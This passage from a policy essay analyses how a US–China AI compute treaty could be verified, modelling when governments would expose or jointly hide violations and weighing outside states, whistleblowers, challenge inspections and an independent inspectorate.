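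The MIRI draft also requires a member that discovers a run above the limit to report it to the Technical Body. The rule is useful, but other members would struggle to prove that a spy agency had known about a run and not reported it.

Washington might prefer to match a Chinese run in secret. In the model used for the nuclear test leaks, *g* was a government's gain from its own breach and *h* the harm from its rival's. Now let *s* be the chance that exposure stops the rival's run at no further cost. If it fails, the treaty collapses into an open race that costs the accuser *r*. Exposure then costs (1 − *s*)*r* on average, and secretly matching the run costs *h* − *g*. Exposure is the better choice only if

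(1 − *s*)*r* < *h* − *g*.

If *h* = 6, *g* = 4 and *r* = 10, a government that matches its rival's run takes a net loss of 2, so exposing the run is better only if doing so has more than an 80% chance of stopping it. A propaganda gain of 3 from exposure would lower that threshold to 50%. A government may therefore stay silent even when its rival's cheating hurts it more than its own cheating helps.

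The timing of detection matters because *s* falls sharply once training has finished. Daley argues that detecting a run after the developer has copied the model provides information but comes too late to serve as a warning. He recommends monitoring during training and a rapid procedure for challenges, so that the accuser could act while the run can still be stopped.

The United States and China could also settle a complaint between themselves. Under the MIRI draft, a member with a concern must tell the accused state, the Director-General and the Council, but nobody has to tell the other members. If one Council member accused the other, the complaint could stay as private as the American notes about Soviet test leaks.

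### Military and intelligence exemptions

The MIRI draft allows different checks at sites that are sensitive for national security, with less physical access for foreign inspectors and more automated monitoring. Scher and colleagues would still require some assurance that these sites were not being used for dangerous AI work, though they explain that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres. They also admit that unequal checks might make the treaty look unfair.

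Some provision of this kind is probably unavoidable. Daley notes that the same cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes, so an inspector looking for a forbidden run could learn a great deal about the other work. Each government would fear what the other was doing at its exempt sites but would also want to protect its own. If China challenged the classification of an American site, it could expect the United States to challenge a Chinese one in return.

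Both governments would plausibly classify more and more data centres as sensitive. They could do this openly, and neither would have much reason to complain until it suspected something dangerous at a particular site. By then it would have only limited evidence, because it had accepted weaker checks. The neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose might help by testing a military model without revealing it, but only if the government submitted the model.

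The Shenzhen understanding on military AI would be even harder to enforce. A commander who approves a hundred targets an hour from an AI-generated list is "involved" in some sense, and if both armed forces wanted to work that way, each could accept the other's loose reading of the word. Harack and colleagues expect rules on AI weapons to remain difficult to verify even after five years of serious work. An earlier 2024 understanding restricting AI control over nuclear weapons may be safer because each country has reason to fear an accidental launch by the other.

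### Lax treatment of domestic companies

A government can weaken a treaty without running a secret project. It might accept a company's incomplete chip register, delay an investigation or describe a general-purpose model as a medical one. The MIRI draft allows exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and "other activities deemed safe", and these exceptions cover some runs above the 10²⁴ limit.

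The two Council members could trade favors on these decisions. Suppose an American company and a Chinese company each want an exception for a doubtful project. If China vetoes the American exception, the United States can veto the Chinese one. If neither uses its veto, each country gains a more capable model, and people elsewhere bear part of the added risk. The inspectors who approve medium-sized runs would also be tempted to trade approvals.

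Trump's wish to leave AI regulation as it is suggests that Washington currently has little interest in policing its AI companies. But Washington would presumably sign a treaty only if its views had changed, so his current position doesn't show how it would behave after signing. The evidence on China is also thin, since Xi's call for human control is compatible with either strict or lenient enforcement.

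Scher and colleagues expect governments to adopt their treaty only after concluding that superintelligence could kill everyone. A leader who believed this would gain nothing from an exception that made superintelligence more likely. But the treaty might have to last for decades, and a later leader might be less worried or think that one more exception was harmless.

### Limits enforced only on other states

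The United States and China would both benefit from unequal enforcement, so they would have the least reason to expose it. Under the MIRI draft, members need the Council's unanimous consent to buy chip-making equipment, even from each other. The Council can also limit the world's annual production of AI chips. A strict policy on equipment would slow the spread of dangerous capabilities and protect the two countries' lead.

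Suppose India wanted to build a chip factory and the Council refused permission, citing a risk that India might later leave the treaty. India could not easily tell whether this concern was sincere. It could recommend an amendment, but the Council need not adopt it. The draft offers members access to AI chips that outsiders would lose, so India might still be better off in the treaty.

Both powers already restrict other countries' access to important supplies. The United States tightened its limits on sales of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen summit, BigGo Finance reported. In 2025 China put export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics, which cut supplies to the United States and other countries, according to Wu. These measures are evidence that both governments will use control over such supplies for national advantage, but not that they collude,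 because the American limits are aimed at China and the Chinese controls were a response to American tariffs.

### Whether the rivalry is strong enough to prevent joint cheating

Many people would doubt that the United States and China would hide each other's violations. The two countries are competing for military and economic leadership, and each has politicians who would welcome proof that the other had broken a treaty. A US president who hid a Chinese violation would risk a leak and an uproar in Congress. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post by the verification hardware company Amodo, argues that good technology could let the two countries slow AI development without having to trust each other.

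The argument is strong when cheating benefits a rival only by improving its position against the other. If both cheat equally, neither gets ahead, so *g* equals *h* and mutual silence is worth nothing. Either government would then expose the other for any propaganda victory. This describes much of the military competition, and it is a good reason to expect either government to expose a secret run that could still be stopped.

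Rivalry is a weaker safeguard where cheating also brings gains that both rivals can enjoy at once, such as faster economic growth or a larger lead over Europe and India. Hostility also varies from month to month and competes with other interests. Wu reported that Trump was "remarkably warm" towards Xi in September, a year after escalating a trade war. The Shenzhen talks covered roughly $60 billion in tariff reductions and the extension of a trade truce. A government might well postpone an accusation about AI to protect a deal of that size.

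### One-sided cheating by China

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue instead that China would sign an AI treaty and break it, while American courts and regulators would make American companies obey it. In their view, China would also gain from any slowdown because it is behind in the most capable models and the chips that run them. They recommend that the United States reject such treaties, develop AI as fast as possible and deny China the necessary technology.

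Their evidence includes attempts to get around American export controls. Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. These cases are good evidence that hardware controls can be evaded, but weaker evidence about whether China would keep its own promises, since it never agreed to the American controls.

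The comparison with the Treaty of Versailles, which limited German armaments after the First World War, is more troubling. Other governments knew that Germany was violating the treaty but lacked the will to act. Exposing the violations would not have been enough, and an AI treaty would similarly need penalties that its members were prepared to impose.

Adversarial separation is much better suited to one-sided cheating than to joint cheating. If only China cheats, the United States has a strong motive to expose it, so better sensors and more inspections should help. The policy Dodge and Hochberg recommend would do nothing about American violations, which matter to every country that an American AI accident might harm.

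Dodge and Hochberg may also overestimate American compliance. Courts can punish a company that breaks the law, but a secret military project would belong to the government itself, and a president who opposed regulation could enforce the treaty weakly. They themselves describe how Washington removed earlier AI rules to increase speed.

Expecting the other side to cheat could lead both sides to cheat. American officials who expected China to cheat would have a reason to prepare a secret programme before finding any violation. Chinese officials who discovered that programme could use it to justify their own. Both governments would then have something to hide, and each would have to consider what accusing the other might reveal about itself.

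## Choosing treaty parties so that someone would expose joint cheating

If Washington and Beijing were both hiding violations of an AI treaty, the treaty would need another party that could detect the violations and would want to disclose them. Negotiators could use the exposure condition to choose that party. For each violation they can foresee, they would name a party that would probably detect it, would be harmed by it and could bear the consequences of disclosing it.

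The same party has to meet all three requirements. After the Baneberry leak, Canada had evidence but little reason to use it, while the non-nuclear states that wanted testing to end had no evidence.

Whether a state can afford to speak is the hardest part to judge. Let *H* be the harm that the violation would do to the state, *s* the chance that disclosure stops it, and *K* the cost of speaking, which is mainly retaliation. The state gains from disclosure if

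*sH* > *K*.

If *H* is 8 and *s* is 50%, disclosure is worth 4 to the state. If a great power could retaliate by cutting off chip supplies worth 6, the state would stay quiet. If three such states published the evidence together and split that punishment equally, each would lose 2, so all three would gain by speaking. The great power might punish each of them in full, but it would then lose more trade and goodwill.

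The table applies the test to the four violations that a treaty led by the United States and China would probably face.

| Violation | Possible holder | How it might find out | Why it would suffer | What might keep it quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One power secretly trains a frontier model | The other power | Intelligence | It falls behind | It may prefer to match the run in secret |
| Both stretch their military exemptions | A state with its own satellites, such as India or France | Images of new data centres | Both powers gain military strength | Arms purchases or an alliance |
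| Both go easy on domestic companies | A state with a strong AI testing institute, such as Britain | Tests of the companies' models | An accident could spread to it | Companies can withdraw access |
| Both enforce limits only on others | States refused chips or equipment | Comparing their refusals | Their industries lose | Fear of losing the supplies they still get |

Joint cheating is hardest to expose under military exemptions, because a satellite can find a data centre but can't show what it is computing. If negotiators can't name someone who would plausibly have evidence of a violation, they should rewrite the rule or admit that it relies on the parties' word.

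### What one outside holder adds

An outsider, meaning a holder that does not share the others' reasons for silence, can be valuable even with poor instruments. The earlier example, with three 80% layers and a 10% chance of common silence, gave 89.3% exposure and left 10.7% of violations hidden. A fourth layer could go to the same holders or to an outsider:

1. If the same holders get a fourth 80% layer, the four together detect 99.84%. Exposure rises only to 0.9 × 0.9984 = 89.9%.
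2. If an outsider who always reports gets a 50% layer instead, it finds half of the violations that would have stayed hidden. The hidden share falls from 10.7% to 5.4%, and exposure rises to 94.6%.

The outsider's layer is much less sensitive than the fourth 80% layer, but it adds about nine times as much.

This advantage disappears if the outsider depends on a great power. Let *r* be the chance that it stays silent when the other holders do. Exposure is then

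0.9 × 0.996 + 0.1 × 0.5 × (1 − *r*),

where 0.996 is the chance that at least one of the four layers detects the violation. If the outsider always follows the others into silence, *r* is 1 and exposure is 89.6%, slightly worse than with the fourth 80% layer.

| Layer added to the original three | Exposure with a 10% chance of common silence | Exposure with a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 39.7% |
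| 80% layer, same holders | 89.9% | 39.9% |
| 50% layer, outsider always reports | 94.6% | 69.8% |
| 50% layer, outsider joins half of the silences | 92.1% | 54.8% |
| 50% layer, outsider joins every silence | 89.6% | 39.8% |
| 20% layer, results always public | 91.4% | 51.7% |

The right-hand column is more realistic for violations that both powers want to commit. The calculation assumes that the outsider's instruments fail independently and that the two powers do not control what the outsider sees. A network tap would not meet the second assumption if its readings passed through an American or Chinese office before reaching the outsider.

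### States that might speak up

India is a fairly good candidate. At the 2025 G20 summit in Johannesburg, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for a global compact on AI and said that systems affecting human life or security "must be responsible and auditable", according to the Deccan Herald. India has satellites and a large intelligence service, and it would have a grievance if the treaty kept it from building chip factories. But it needs American chips and shares a disputed border with China.

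An outsider may be able to expose cheating by both powers by accusing only one. If India exposed a Chinese violation, China would have little reason to keep quiet about American ones and might reveal them. The United States could foresee this and press India to say nothing, even though China is its rival.

States in the chip supply chain have better information. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a few factories, mostly belonging to Taiwan's TSMC, produce nearly all of those chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests comparing customs records with declared data centres. If a region imported far more chips than its declared sites needed, inspectors would know to search there for undeclared ones. A cheating state could respond by making chips at home or using older ones.

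However, these states do less well on the rest of the test. Joint cheating would probably increase their sales, and some depend on American protection. China does not recognise Taiwan as a state, so Taiwan might be unable to join. In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to safeguard AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). Partners in such a pact may be quick to expose China and slow to expose the United States. Having supply-chain states automatically send production and export totals to every member would be safer than relying on them to make accusations.

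### Employees and public evidence

An employee who knows about a forbidden training run may not share the government's interest in hiding it. If 50 people know and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If only ten know, the chance falls to 18%, so a government would try to keep the group small.

Rewards for whistleblowers might help expose joint cheating. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues describe a 2016 case in which three people revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. The bank paid $415 million, and the whistleblowers received $83 million. A treaty body might never collect a fine from a great power, so it would need to hold the reward money in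 advance. It would also need countries willing to take in the informants and their families.

Baker and colleagues favour narrow, non-public reporting, which protects secrets but lets whoever receives a report suppress it. A treaty could require each report to go to several offices at once, including one run by a state outside the two great powers. Contact with employees should be in person, as Wasil and colleagues suggest, because a government could block phones and email.

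Outsiders can analyse published data without anyone's permission, which avoids the problem of buried reports. The Open Nuclear Network, a non-governmental group, used commercial satellite images to reveal new tunnelling and drilling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site. Analysts could look for data centres in a similar way, by their cooling equipment and heat. Economists have questioned China's reported growth by comparing it with the country's energy use, and a similar check could find electricity use that declared computing does not explain.

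These methods are easy to evade. Wasil and colleagues note that a state could put a data centre underground, release its heat into a large body of water or build it inside a power station. Baker and colleagues therefore treat open-source information as a supplement to the main layers. But in the calculation above, a public source that finds only 20% of violations adds more than another excellent layer with the same holders. Chip totals and electricity use by region could be published under the treaty, along with proofs that anyone can check, without revealing what any company was training.

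### Challenge inspections and why nobody asked for one

Outsiders with suspicions but little evidence need a way to get inspectors into a site. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and bans chemical weapons worldwide, gives every member such a right. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a challenge inspection works as follows:

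1. Any member may request an inspection of any place under another member's control. It has to give the information behind its suspicion.
2. The request goes at the same time to the Executive Council, a committee of member states, and to the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections.
3. The Council has 12 hours to block the request, by a three-quarters majority of all its members, if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.
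4. The Director-General tells the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach its border.
5. The accused state has to give access, but may protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons.
6. The inspectors' final report goes to every member. If the accuser abused its right, the Council considers making it pay some of the cost.

Blocking an inspection takes 31 of the Council's 41 votes, so a great power with a dozen loyal allies could not do it. This rule is far better for third parties than the veto in the MIRI draft.

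Yet no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the early years but never requested one. Even after a chemical attack killed about 43 people in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) still called a request "uncharted territory".

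The voting rule strongly favours the accuser, so it cannot explain this. But the accuser has to reveal some of its intelligence, and a competent cheat might clean up the site before the inspectors arrived. A clean report would then embarrass the accuser and help the cheat. The accused state could also request an inspection in return. In Syria, the OPCW and the UN had already set up other investigations, so a challenge inspection may have seemed unnecessary.

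Politics also affected how the OPCW handled non-compliance. In *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Trapp (2019) writes that the OPCW avoided calling administrative failures "non-compliance" so as not to create animosity. Trapp, a chemist who worked for the OPCW for 13 years, thinks this cooperative approach worked well until the attacks in Syria divided the members. According to Al-Bab (2019), a website on Middle Eastern politics, a small group of countries led by Russia repeatedly tried to obstruct the Syrian investigations. Former Director-General Ahmet Üzümcü spoke of "a political reality that prevents action beyond a certain point".

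The right to request an inspection may deter some cheating even if no member has used it, since a government can't be sure that nobody will. But the threat probably becomes less believable each time a member accuses another of cheating without requesting an inspection. The Arms Control Association (2021) urged members to set a precedent. An AI treaty could make requests seem less like accusations by giving each member a small annual quota of inspections that need no stated reason. New START allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 such inspections a year, so arriving at a site did not amount to an accusation.

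The 12 hours' notice would need adapting for AI. Chemical weapons leave residues, and nobody can move thousands of AI chips overnight, but a company could stop a training run and erase its records within minutes. Inspectors would therefore need sealed logs from before the request.

### An inspectorate that can act without an accusation

The OPCW's staff may not take instructions from any government, and its inspectors have legal immunity. Trapp treats these protections as essential to the process, along with wide recruitment and sound scientific methods. The secretariat establishes the facts and the member states judge whether those facts amount to a violation, so inspectors can report an awkward finding without having to propose a punishment.

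Syria's chemical weapons declaration tested how much a body like the OPCW can do. From 2014 the OPCW could not confirm that the declaration was accurate or complete. In May 2026, after the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government, its inspectors found undeclared weapons, including rockets of the type used in the 2013 Ghouta attack. The new government had arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The secretariat had been right to withhold its approval, but it could not find the weapons until Syria's government cooperated. Russia's delegate responded that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself".

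Even a secretariat with strong legal protection needs money. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, reports that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, putting that work at risk. An AI inspectorate would need fixed contributions, just as a common fund for randomly assigned auditors would.

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, June 2026) analyzes how past treaties arranged their inspections, using an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015.

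| Feature | Two-party treaties | Treaties with more parties |
|---|---|---|
| Parties inspect each other | 95% | Less common |
| An institution inspects | 4.9% | 47.4% |
| Clauses against interfering with national surveillance, such as satellites | All 10 | None |
| Bans on concealment from such surveillance | All 7 | None |

They also found that institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by the parties. They conclude that a treaty with many members should have its own inspectorate. This is reasonable, because hundreds of separate inspections between pairs of states would be hard to organise, and a neutral inspectorate's findings are harder to dismiss. But the figures show what negotiators chose, not which inspectors caught more cheating. Institutions did the inspecting in slightly under half of the multilateral cases, so the precedent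 is weaker than the comparison with two-party treaties suggests.

The surveillance clauses could matter more to outsiders. If an AI treaty protected every member's right to watch from space and banned concealment, India or France could look for hidden data centres without asking either great power.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new body with three parts. A monitoring network would continuously collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with readings that companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely and others after an anomaly or at a member's request. Some computing anomalies would automatically trigger a challenge inspection. The researchers argue that states do not request challenge inspections when the violator has a great-power patron, so the system should not depend on an accusation. Their explanation fits Syria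 better than Iran, but automatic inspections would help in both cases.

Even with automatic inspection triggers, someone has to set the thresholds. If the United States and China chose them, they could set them just above their own secret activity. The secretariat should probably set them with advice from outside scientists, and members should be able to see when it changes one. It should also randomly inspect some sites below the threshold, because a cheating country that knows the threshold will try to stay under it.

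Staffing could be harder than the legal design. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the OPCW and the nuclear agency at $80,000–130,000 a year, and senior engineers' pay at frontier AI companies at $500,000–3 million. The OPCW also limits staff to seven years, so it loses experienced people. An AI inspectorate could pay more and allow longer careers, but it would still lose some of its best staff to companies they had inspected.

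### Who would take part in the Manchester Compact

Britain has proposed the nearest thing to a wider agreement. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, to be agreed during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent experts who can check developers, and beneficial use. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, plans to publish proposed standards for discussion.

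Burnham has not published a list of participants. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, describes a "coalition of the willing" in which rich countries would unite around common standards. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can lead through the G20 but needs the United States and China on board.

The whole G20 would look promising on the selection test. It includes India, Japan and South Korea, and the Netherlands would be represented through the European Union, but Taiwan would be missing. A coalition of rich countries would be much weaker because most of its members would probably be American allies, which might reliably expose cheating by China but hesitate to expose cheating by the United States.

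*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham presents Britain as an honest broker. Britain has a capable testing institute and would suffer from a serious AI accident. But it relies heavily on American intelligence, and the institute depends on companies for access to unreleased models. In the 1970s, American diplomats usually told the British in advance about their private complaints over leaks from Soviet nuclear tests, and the channel stayed confidential. Britain would be a more convincing outsider if it shared the job of verification with a state without these ties. Its offer to open the institute's expertise to other countries could help such a state test models itself.

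The compact's independent experts may be its most useful feature, but that depends largely on who chooses them and who receives their reports. If each government picks the experts for its own companies, the compact will recreate the conflict of interest that distorted pollution audits in Gujarat. A better version would let any participant request a check and would send the conclusions to every participant.

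Agreement on anything this strong will be difficult. In September 2026 all the G20's members, including China and Russia, backed an American framework for light regulation, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* reported that the members also supported Washington's push to avoid creating new AI regulators. Governments that dislike regulators may also oppose an inspectorate, even though it need not regulate anyone.

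### The costs of more holders

The more parties hold raw data, the more likely a leak becomes. If each holder has a 3% chance of leaking a serious secret in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 11% with four holders and 46% with twenty. This is a strong argument against sending raw data to everyone, because a stolen model could let a country or a criminal group skip the training run that the treaty restricts. The treaty could limit raw readings to a few holders, including at least one outsider, and send the other members only the conclusions. The outsider must be free to tell all the members if it disagrees with a conclusion.

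Wider membership slows decisions only if every member has to agree. In the Oil-for-Food Programme, fifteen governments had to agree, which blocked most responses to the surcharges. A treaty could avoid much of this problem by separating the right to report from the right to decide. For example, twenty states could each have the right to disclose evidence or request an inspection, while a smaller council decided penalties by majority vote.

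The same separation addresses much of the worry about bribery. If each holder can speak alone, a cheat has to silence every holder that has found the violation, so adding holders makes concealment harder. If inspections need everyone's consent, the cheat has to win over only one government, so adding holders makes inspections easier to block. Extra holders could still help less than expected if each waited for another to take the risk of speaking. A duty to send evidence to the secretariat within a few days would reduce the temptation to wait.

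False accusations are a more serious problem. Suppose there are 200 large data centres, two of which break the rules each year. An outsider that detects half of the violations and wrongly suspects 2% of the innocent sites would raise about five alarms a year, only one of them correct. Publishing each alarm as an accusation would soon ruin the outsider's credibility and perhaps the treaty's. An alarm should first lead to a quick inspection by a different team, with a deadline after which all members learn the result. The chemical convention's financial penalty for abusive requests is also worth copying, provided it applies only to requests made in bad faith.

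The strongest objection is that the great powers may refuse to join. The United States has rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies, and China might be unwilling to let Indian or Japanese inspectors into its data centres. A treaty between just these two countries could be much better than no treaty.

How much negotiators should risk to include an outsider depends on the violation. Suppose a two-power treaty has a 30% chance of being signed. With three 80% layers and a 10% chance of common silence, it has about a 27% chance of exposing a violation (0.3 × 0.893). A treaty with the outsider would do as well if it had at least a 28% chance of being signed, so including the outsider would justify only a small risk to the negotiations. If the chance of common silence is 60%, the treaty with the outsider needs only a 17% chance of being signed. This comparison ignores the treaty's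 benefits other than exposure, but it suggests that negotiators should push hardest for outsiders where both powers want to cheat.

If the two powers still refused, other states could watch from outside the treaty. They could use satellite images, customs records and whistleblowers without the suspected country's permission. A group of states could pool this evidence, offer asylum to informants and publish joint findings. The group would miss much of what happens inside data centres, but its members would owe the two powers no confidentiality under the treaty. Countries that make chips and chip-making equipment could go further and sell only to buyers that accept outside checks, but they would risk a large part of their income and perhaps American protection.
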